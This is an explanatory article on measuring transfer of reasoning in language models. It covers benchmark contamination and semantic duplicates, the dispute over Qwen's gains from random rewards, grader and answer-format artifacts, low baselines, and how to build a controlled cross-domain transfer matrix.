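A semantic duplicate is worded differently from the test problem, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) count a training example as a semantic duplicate if it sets the same task, sets a broader task that includes it, or supplies the key insight. One problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. They found a training document that does this with different code, which a search for matching text would miss. The puzzles about Ana's shifts and Omar's chair are also semantic duplicates. A model that had learned the answer to one could solve the other by noticing that they match, which takes some generality, but less than solving a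 new constraint puzzle.

The training data may also contain thousands of seating puzzles, none equivalent to any in the test. The model can learn from them how people usually write such puzzles and which shortcuts work. Learning this would make it better at new seating puzzles, but may not help it with anything else. Such practice is legitimate, and researchers can adjust for it by giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

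### Why random rewards raised Qwen's math scores

A dispute about Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has a skill or saw the test problems in training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but replaced the reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. Before this training, their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 math problems.

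| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| The most common answer, only on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box, as the prompt requested | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards helped other models much less. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed about the same or got worse.

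Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so Qwen's gain must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues looked most closely at a habit they call code reasoning. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code can't be the whole explanation, because when the training rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no code, the model still gained as much on MATH-500 as before.

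Random rewards may still push a model in a consistent direction because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits its updates. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes the words in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out over time. But GRPO also uses "clipping", which limits how far a word's probability can move in one round, typically to 20% of its old value. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a word at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restrains its increases. The model may therefore drift toward whatever it already tended to write. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues make this bias their central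 explanation and state that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

### Evidence of a leak

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorized the test. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. One MATH-500 problem reads "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Given only the words up to "is", the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word and then answered correctly. The table gives the results for problems cut at 60%. LiveMathBench is a newer test, and they used its May 2025 version.

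| Test and measure | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500, correct answer to the incomplete problem | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, correct answer to the incomplete problem | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model probably could not do this for over half of MATH-500 unless the problems had been in its training data. The comparisons are essential because some endings are easy to guess. When the models saw 80% of each problem, both gave the exact ending for 5% of LiveMathBench problems, and Llama did so for 17.8% of MATH-500 problems.

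A leak alone doesn't prove that it caused the gains from random rewards. Some of the evidence that it did comes from Shao and colleagues, who also tested the model on AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, the substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. The gains would be expected to follow this pattern if they depended on leaked problems. But each year has only 30 problems, so a difference of 10 points is only three problems.

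### How much of the gain was real

Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when a chat template was applied, which adds fixed markers to present a question as a turn in a conversation. The base models had not trained on such conversations. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well as it had without the template before training, so much of its apparent improvement in mathematics was adaptation to the template.

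Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported base model scores well below those in official releases or standardized tests. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the base model did when properly tested. They compared published scores, some of which came from prompts containing worked examples, so part of the difference may reflect the test conditions. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

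To see what random rewards do when nothing has leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. The program combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, and a model hardly ever gets them exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

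reward = 1 − ½ × min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the right one. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 210 scores 0.475 and an answer of 200.5 scores about 0.75.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding bad answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues reasoned that if Qwen's strength in mathematics explained the gains on MATH-500, random rewards should have helped on these problems too. They concluded that the MATH-500 gains came mainly from contamination.

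The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Besides being new, RandomCalculation demands long, exact calculation, whereas much of the difficulty in MATH-500 lies in finding a method. The correct reward also gave partial credit, while the random one was all or nothing. The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve performance on mathematics in general, but it can't show that they worked on MATH-500 because its problems had leaked.

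### What remains disputed

In a separate study, *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that a leak is not the full explanation. They propose that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, meaning that at least one of several attempts is usually right. They tested this on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to need little outside knowledge. On the problems that use newly defined mathematical operations, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. Yet when given the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each of these problems, the model could not complete any of them exactly. On the logic problems, where the model was weak, random rewards lowered its score from 8.0% to 6.8%, while correct rewards raised it to 46.4%.

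Truncated prompts can't reveal semantic duplicates, so the model may have seen the operations problems in other wording. Learning the answer format probably also accounts for part of the gain, since rewarding format alone added 10 points. Still, the result makes it unlikely that random rewards work only on tests that leaked into the training data.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also reject contamination as the cause, but on weaker grounds. Random rewards helped a version of Llama that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, and in one run raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% before the training became unstable. However, they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of contamination on MATH-500. A contaminated 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did not gain as much, which suggests that contamination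 is not sufficient, but it could still have contributed to Llama's gain.

They disagree with Shao and colleagues about clipping too. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved with clipping turned off and sometimes got worse with it on, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of the words or word fragments. They suggest instead that strong models suffer less from random rewards. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem, c of them correct, and an answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average. Compared with accurate rewards, random ones cost the correct answers an average total credit of

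c × (G − c) / G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, which may help explain why training is steadier for strong models. But this loss equals the total credit that accurate rewards would have given the correct answers. Random rewards therefore give those answers no credit on average, so the formula gives no reason to expect the score to go up.

Chance may explain some of the conflict. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards improved a Qwen model in one run and harmed it in another with a different random seed. Two algorithms that follow the reward without GRPO's biases left performance flat.

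In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memory retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As they continued training the model with wrong rewards, it assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but became worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. By strengthening or weakening certain internal parts of Qwen, the researchers could also raise or lower its performance on the tests they considered contaminated.

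This fits the idea that the training brings out memorized answers, but the way Yan and colleagues selected problems weakens the evidence. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterward, which assumes what they set out to show. MinervaMath, one of the two tests they chose for studying contamination, also shows little sign of a word-for-word leak. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it completed only 0.37% of them.

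Qwen had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500, but researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains and what role clipping plays. The disagreement matters less for a claim about general reasoning, because retrieving answers, writing more code and adjusting to a template all draw on what the base model could already do. An experimenter who sees a 20-point rise on a test the model has already seen should check how much of it random rewards would have produced. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends making this comparison and repeating the experiment on several model families.

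### Semantic duplicates in an open training set

Looking for semantic duplicates requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search it. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program turned each passage and each test problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and selected the passages closest to each problem. A language model then judged whether each selected passage was a duplicate of the problem.

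The training data contained at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP. Developers use filters to remove test problems from training data, and most of the filters tested look for shared strings of text. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All of them together removed 10.9% of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

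Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. But false matches could make the figures too high. For every problem, the search considered up to 100 passages from each of five datasets. Over 500 checks, a false-match rate of 0.2% would give about 63% of clean problems at least one false match. In a check by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a category. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the judge had flagged, which should have removed many of the errors. Counting only the closest passage leaves less room for false matches, and gives about 28% for CodeForces and 90% for MBPP.

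Semantic duplicates can arise without anyone copying the test. Combining nested lists, for example, is a standard programming exercise, so a large collection of code will contain many versions of it. For a claim about general reasoning, the duplicates' effect on the score matters more than their origin.

The search also found that at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The developers have since corrected this.

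### Do the gains spread beyond the test?

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote new duplicates of half the problems in a test and trained Olmo 3 to imitate worked solutions to those duplicates. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves, and on a related test as a control. In MuSR, for example, the model reads a murder mystery and decides which of two suspects is guilty. A semantic duplicate tells a new story with the same clues and logic. The table shows accuracy for one type of semantic duplicate from each test.

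| Test | Before training | After, half with duplicates | After, other half | Control test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on mysteries with no duplicates in the training data as on those with duplicates. It could not have done this by remembering particular solutions, so it must have learned something about MuSR mysteries in general. Training on passages that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates made almost no difference, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to new problems from the same test but not to related tests.

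They also tested a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem, so they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate and compared the result with training on clean data. On mysteries without duplicates, the gain was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

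These gains are large enough to distort a comparison between models, but the models' exposure to duplicates was less natural than the rate suggests. All 125 mysteries in one half had duplicates at once, so one training example in twenty was a murder mystery, and the models went through the data ten times. Halfway through training, Olmo 3 showed no benefit on the mysteries without duplicates, and part of its final advantage came from a decline in the model trained on clean data.

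The evidence that duplicates inflate a test's score is stronger than the evidence that the model learned nothing of wider use. Most of the control scores stayed flat, but Spiesberger and colleagues warn that their controls are imperfect. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would earn about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to register an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which are a poor control for logic puzzles. HumanEval is a closer match for MBPP because both test programming, and the HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points. Qwen3-8B also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

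### How to check a test

If the training data is public, the search should start with exact matches and then use embeddings to find passages with similar meaning. A person should read samples of both the pairs an automatic judge accepts as matches and the pairs it rejects. It also helps to run the same search on problems written after the data was collected. If those have nearly as many semantic duplicates as the test problems do, the test probably consists of common exercises, and the duplicates could be there without anyone having leaked the test.

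Truncated prompts can reveal leaked test problems without access to the training data. The experimenter shows the model the first 60% of each problem, has it continue with the most probable token at every step, and counts exact completions and correct answers. Repeating the procedure on newer problems, and on another model, shows how many endings can be guessed. A high rate of exact completion is strong evidence of a leak, but a low rate does not rule out contamination, because a model can benefit from a semantic duplicate without knowing the wording of the test problem. Detectors that rely on signs of memorization can also become less sensitive after a model is trained further.

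The next check compares old problems with new ones of the same kind. Suppose a model scores 80% on problems published before its training data ended and 60% on later ones, while a reference model whose training ended before either set appeared scores 50% and 45%. The new problems seem about 5 points harder, so contamination or some other difference between the models would explain the remaining drop of roughly 15 points. The comparison needs hundreds of problems to detect modest effects. Some old tests are no longer worth running. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI judged in February 2026 that this widely used test of software repair was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

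Finally, the experimenter should add a control test, chosen before the training. It should require the same skill, come from a different source and leave room for the score to rise or fall. For the rota experiment, this could be a set of seating-plan problems by an author who had not seen the original test. If the original score rises by 20 points and the control score stays level, the model has probably learned something specific to the original test. If both rise, the skill may be general, but the experimenter has to check the control test for leaks too.

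## Separating reasoning from familiarity with the answer format

Training can raise a model's scores in every domain at once without improving its reasoning, even if no test problem has leaked, because scores also depend on how the model presents its answers. A grading program has to find the final answer in each response before checking it. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), the standard grading program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, looks for a simple pattern such as "Answer: B" or takes the last capital letter. Under the second rule, a model that correctly answered "B is right, and the closest alternative was C" would be marked wrong.

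Some models keep writing until they reach the length limit and never give an answer. Others finish but put the answer where the scoring program doesn't read it. Training on rota puzzles could fix both problems and also teach the model to write out its steps before answering. Scores would then rise on seating plans, contract law and medicine too.

### Scores below the guessing rate

If a base model scores worse than guessing, the grader may be failing to recognize its answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. They trained two versions to imitate a larger model's solutions, one using solutions written with the larger model's thinking mode on and the other using solutions written with it off. They trained the third with reinforcement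 learning.

One of the tests was ACPBench, a set of planning problems by Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024). In a typical problem, eight people each hold one item, and the solver has to say which of four proposed exchanges is possible. Huan and colleagues used only the four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%. The last column below gives the average score on their tests of graduate-level science, programming and healthcare knowledge.

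| Model | Mathematics (four tests) | ACPBench | Other reasoning (three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 10.7% | 36.6% |
| Imitation, thinking on | 49.8% | 68.6% | 37.5% |
| Imitation, thinking off | 32.3% | 69.3% | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 65.4% | 46.2% |

A score is the share of responses with a readable answer, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. The base model scored 10.7%. If its readable answers were only guesses, 43% of its responses had one. If it did better than guessing, the share was lower. The grader therefore probably found no valid answer in more than half of the responses.

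A consistent mistake can also push a score below chance, as it did for Wason's first students. But the trained models' results suggest that the cause here was unfamiliarity with the answer format. Of the three models, the one that imitated solutions without thinking gained the least in mathematics, less than 5 points, and the most in planning, almost 59 points. It probably didn't learn so much about planning from so little progress in mathematics.

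The two imitation models gain about 15 and 14 points on the non-mathematical reasoning tests when ACPBench is included, but without it one gains 0.9 points and the other loses 0.9. The reinforcement learning model's gain falls from about 21 points to 9.5. Leaving out ACPBench strengthens Huan and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation, but it also removes most of the evidence that imitation transferred to other reasoning at all. ACPBench has an even more distorting effect on their Transferability Index, which divides each gain by the base model's score.

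Problems with the answer format can also make a skill seem to disappear. On HaluEval, the model answers yes or no to whether a text contains invented facts, so random guessing would score about 50%. The base model scored 35.7% and the imitation models 2.3% and 3.3%. The imitation models may have lost the habit of giving a plain yes or no, although Huan and colleagues attribute falls like this to models forgetting general abilities.

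Hu and colleagues provide another example. In their full results, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 32.6% on PubMedQA, a medical test with three options, and a version with extra training in finance scored 12.8%. They report these as 3.26% and 1.28% in the text, with the decimal point misplaced. The base model was close to the guessing rate of 33%, and only the trained model was well below it, so the fall is weak evidence that training in finance harms medical reasoning.

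Some of the other base models did start far below chance. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 7.6% on PubMedQA and 4.3% on TabFact, a true-or-false test about tables. After reinforcement learning on programming, it scored 63.2% and 64.7%. Before that training, it had also solved only 5% of the basic programming problems in MBPP, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 67%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at easy programming, so most of its answers were probably unreadable or missing. Skywork-o1 instead fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact after training on mathematics and code.

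These failures inflate some of the gains and some of the losses in Hu and colleagues' comparison of 18 published models, so its averages are hard to interpret. Their own training experiments deserve more weight. The main base model in those experiments scored 62% on PubMedQA and 67% on TabFact, well above chance.

A test without answer options has no useful guessing rate, but comparing a model's scores on two related tests can reveal that the answer format is lowering one of them. Hu and colleagues found that the model Eurus-2-7B-SFT solved 81% of GSM8K but only 8% of MATH-500. MATH-500 is harder, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 46% of it despite scoring slightly lower than Eurus on GSM8K (77%). After reinforcement learning, Eurus reached 77% on MATH-500, and much of that gain probably came from writing answers in a form the grader could read.

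### Is writing out the steps a skill?

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to subtract the benefit of written steps from a claimed gain in reasoning. One view is that writing steps is a surface habit. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email, then counted the words, or fragments of words, that the base model would have ranked lower as the next choice. They found 14 in the response from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 158 in the response from the model trained to imitate thinking, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Such words add little to a resignation email, so the second model seems to have learned a manner of writing and applied it regardless of the task.

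The opposing view is that reasoning consists largely of splitting a problem into parts, keeping track of results and checking them. A model that starts doing this in unfamiliar subjects has learned something general, even if a well-chosen prompt could have produced the same behavior. Similarly, we would give a pupil more credit for checking her work without a reminder. Hu and colleagues found that solutions in mathematics and code contain similar kinds of steps, which gives this view some support but doesn't show that a model good at the steps in one subject is good at them in the other.

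The control for longer answers makes this disagreement less important. If the base model catches up when given the same instructions and room to write, the training changed when the model reasons but not how well. That change helps people who ask questions without special instructions, but it matters less to a safety researcher assessing whether the model could plan a cyberattack, because an attacker can add the same instructions.

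### Giving every model the same practice

Familiarity with the test format can also distort comparisons between models from different developers. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper uses "training on the test task" to mean that developers use knowledge of a test to prepare a model for that kind of question, for example by adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text.

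To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the guessing rate and C is the computation used in pretraining. The constant c is the point on the log scale where scores begin to rise above guessing, and α is how steeply they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

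They then trained all the models on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The researchers could also create such a lead artificially by training only some of the older models on the practice questions. Those models pulled ahead by a similar amount, and training all the models further removed the difference.

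Changing the question format gave the clearest evidence that newer models were better mainly at answering questions with lettered options, and did not necessarily know more. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, researchers usually don't show the model a list of options. Instead, they calculate which of four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, a large lead appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test disappeared.

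The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because 600,000 mathematics problems can teach both mathematics and the answer format, so the older models may have caught up by learning to reason better. Equal practice easily erased the newer models' lead, but we can't tell from this how much of the lead came from familiarity with the format. It also changed the rankings substantially, moving the average model by 7.7 places on GSM8K and one model by 21.

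In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, separately for each of 24 tests. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to measure how well two tests agreed about the order of the models. After training, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two tests then ordered a pair of models the same way about 88% of the time, up from 76%. For Natural Questions Open, which requires a written answer, average agreement with the other tests rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

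Much of the disagreement between tests therefore came from unequal preparation. But consistent rankings are not evidence of transfer, because a model could rank highly on every test by learning each task well on its own.

Equal practice creates a problem in a transfer experiment, because a domain is no longer held out if the models practice on it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that multiple-choice practice for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which suggests that the practice material need not closely resemble the test. An experimenter studying transfer from rotas to seating plans could therefore let both models practice on lettered questions about another subject, such as geography.

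### Baselines that were too low

Chandak and colleagues re-evaluated seven papers on reinforcement learning and list several ways an experimenter can underestimate a base model. The prompt may specify the wrong format, the grader may misread answers, the length limit may be too short, or the settings that control randomness may differ from the developer's recommendations.

The most striking case is the experiments with random rewards, where Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 before training. Chandak and colleagues preferred the 64.3% reported in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-examined mathematical tests and found many recent conclusions too optimistic. Two other teams had published 63.6% and 64.8% for the same model.

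With the higher baseline, the gain from correct rewards would fall from 29.1 points to about 14, and the gain from rewarding any answer written inside a box would disappear. The latter gain was 13.8 points in the latest version of the paper and 16.4 in the version that Chandak and colleagues examined. Training with the box reward brought the model to between 63% and 66%, about what it scored under better testing without any training.

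A critic replied that better testing might also raise the trained models' scores by 15 points, so the gains from training would remain. Testing each model before and after training under the same improved conditions would show whether they do. Chandak and colleagues agreed, but said that to their knowledge the trained models had not been released. The critic fairly concluded that the original papers had provided too little evidence, not that they were wrong. Still, a model that has already learned to finish and box its answers would probably improve less with a better prompt than its base model would.

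### Controls for format and length

Suppose a model trained on rotas improves from 40% to 60% on four-option questions about seating plans. The table uses invented figures to show how an experimenter could divide this 20-point gain. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | Base model | Trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, strict grading | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
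| Best prompt for each model | 45% | 61% | 16 points |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 48% | 61% | 13 points |
| Lenient answer extraction | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Format-only training for the base model | 53% | 62% | 9 points |
| Equal answer length | 55% | 62% | 7 points |

The format controls remove 11 points and equal length removes another 2. The remaining 7 points may reflect better reasoning, or something these controls don't cover, such as leaked problems. The amount each control removes depends on the order, because the controls overlap. For instance, worked examples also show the model where to put its answer, so lenient extraction would have removed more if it had come first.

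The experimenter should try the same number of prompts on both models and choose the best prompt using a separate set of problems. Otherwise, a prompt may score highest by luck. The worked examples should come from an unrelated domain. Solved seating plans would show the format, but they might also teach the base model how to solve seating plans, which would hide a real gain.

Lenient extraction accepts any clear final answer, wherever it appears. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* that it greatly inflated the scores of untrained models. When they asked a base model whether 347 true theorems were true, it ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of them. They therefore counted a response as correct only if the model committed to an answer. It is best to report scores under both the lenient and the stricter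 rule, along with the share of responses that contain no answer.

Format-only training rewards the model for finishing and marking its answer properly, whether or not the answer is right, as with Shao and colleagues' reward for boxed answers. This training may also bring out other habits, such as Qwen's tendency to write code. That is acceptable in a control because the reward carries no information about how to solve the problems.

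It is hard to get solutions of equal length from a base model and a trained model. A tight length limit cuts off a trained model that has learned to write long solutions, and a generous limit does not help a base model that stops early. The experimenter should compare the models at several limits and prompt the base model to continue when it stops too soon.

The last control is to test the model in a format unlike the one used in training. Kokel and colleagues asked about the same planning tasks in multiple-choice and yes-or-no form. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, improved considerably on previous models in the multiple-choice form but made no notable progress in the yes-or-no form. A broad improvement in planning should have helped with both.

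Zouak and colleagues used a more unusual training format. They removed one condition from each of several thousand undergraduate theorems to make false statements, then trained the model Qwen3-4B to disprove them, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model had to describe a counterexample in one line of Python, which a program checked. They also tested the model on ordinary mathematics, using the same prompt at every stage. The scores after training are averages over four runs that used the reward without partial credit.

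| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13% | 55% | 65% |
| GSM8K | 83% | 82% | 88% |

Zouak and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise in MATH-500 scores came from better formatting, because the base model often failed to follow the answer template. Training on one-line Python expressions evidently made the model better at following a quite different template. Testing in a different format from training therefore rules out familiarity with a particular format as the explanation for a gain, but not a general improvement in following format instructions.

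They regard GSM8K as the better measure of reasoning because the base model already formatted its answers correctly there. Imitation did not raise the model's score, and reinforcement learning raised it by 5 points. This is better evidence of transfer than the 52-point gain on MATH-500, but the base model tended to run out of room before finishing its answers. If this happened on just one in twenty GSM8K problems, and the model could otherwise have solved them, finishing those answers would account for the whole gain. Counting the unfinished answers at each stage of training would show whether it does.

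## Training on one domain and testing on others

The most direct way to test whether a reasoning skill transfers is to train a model on one domain and measure how its scores change in others. Controls for leaked problems and answer format make the scores more trustworthy, but they don't show what caused a change. To identify the cause, the experimenter has to choose the training data and keep everything else the same.

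### Why released models are weak evidence

Testing models that others have already trained takes less compute than training new ones. Hu and colleagues began by collecting 18 open models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, finance or other material, and comparing each with its base model on 16 tests. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had been trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

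This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training domain, because the developers also used different algorithms, training lengths and problems. Three of the models started from the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and were trained only on mathematics. Outside mathematics, one gained 1.7 points, one lost 0.3 and one lost 1.3.

A fourth model, DeepCoder-1.5B, had the same starting point but was trained only on code. It scored higher than DeepScaleR, the best of the three mathematics models, on all four mathematics tests, including GSM8K (84.8% versus 82.3%). The more likely explanation is that DeepCoder's developers trained it longer or picked better problems, not that code is better training for mathematics than mathematics is.

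Released models are also a selected group, because developers tend to publish the runs that did well on the tests they cared about. Hu and colleagues narrowed the group further by searching only among models with at least 10 likes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Both kinds of selection favor models that improved in the domain they were trained on, which would widen the gap between that domain and others even if training did not tend to produce narrow gains.

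### How to build a transfer matrix

Training copies of the same saved model, each on a different domain, removes most of these differences. The training sets should contain the same number of problems and be about equally hard for that model. Difficulty matters because GRPO, the usual algorithm, gets no training signal from a problem if the model's attempts are all correct or all incorrect, so a set with many such problems provides less training than its size suggests.

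The copies should also get the same number of updates and the same length limit. Copies trained on the same number of problems may still use different amounts of computation, since a model may write ten times as much about a geometry problem as about a legal question. A reasonable compromise is to fix the number of problems and updates and report how much text each copy generated.

Another copy of the model serves as a control. It trains on material that doesn't require the skill but has the same answer format and the same kind of reward. For the rota experiment, this could be multiple-choice geography questions that the model has to discuss before answering. If the control copy gains 6 points on seating plans, a copy trained on rotas has to gain more than 6 before anyone can attribute any of its improvement to the rota training.

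The experimenter then repeats every run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the problems and the model's random choices. Three domains, one control and five seeds make 20 training runs. Finally, the experimenter tests every copy on every domain, including its own, and records the changes in score in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The figures below are invented.

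| Trained on | Rotas | Seating plans | Timetables | Shift swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotas | +30 | +18 | +16 | +7 |
| Seating plans | +17 | +28 | +15 | +6 |
| Timetables | +8 | +7 | +9 | +6 |
| Geography (control) | +6 | +6 | +5 | +6 |

Relative to the control, training on rotas adds 12 points on seating plans and 11 on timetables, but only 1 on shift swaps, which need a different procedure. One would expect this pattern from a skill of satisfying constraints.

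The timetable row is harder to interpret. The copy trained on timetables gained little on the other tests, but it also gained only 4 points more than the control on the timetable test. Training on rotas raised the timetable score by 16 points, so the score can rise, and the timetable training set probably taught the model very little. A failure to transfer is informative only if the copy learned something it could transfer. An experimenter who tested each copy only on the other domains would not see how little this copy gained on its own.

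### Three copies of a small model

Hu and colleagues' second experiment follows part of this plan. They used GRPO to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning). All three copies were trained with the same settings and went through their problems once. The experiment had no control copy. The first row below shows the base model's scores on some of the tests, and the other rows show how many points each trained copy gained or lost relative to the base model.

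| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | BigCodeBench | PubMedQA | LegalBench | FinBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.7% | 84.2% | 65.2% | 11.2% | 61.6% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| Mathematics | +4.2 | +2.9 | +3.7 | −0.3 | +2.0 | −0.1 | −7.3 |
| Code | −4.7 | +0.5 | −12.2 | +14.1 | +4.6 | +0.5 | −4.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.0 | +1.0 | −6.1 | −1.2 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −10.6 |

Hu and colleagues pooled each copy's results on all the tests outside its training domain. No copy improved significantly on these tests overall, and the copies trained on mathematics and code got significantly worse. They conclude that gains spread between domains with similar reasoning patterns, such as mathematics and code, but not from those domains to knowledge tasks.

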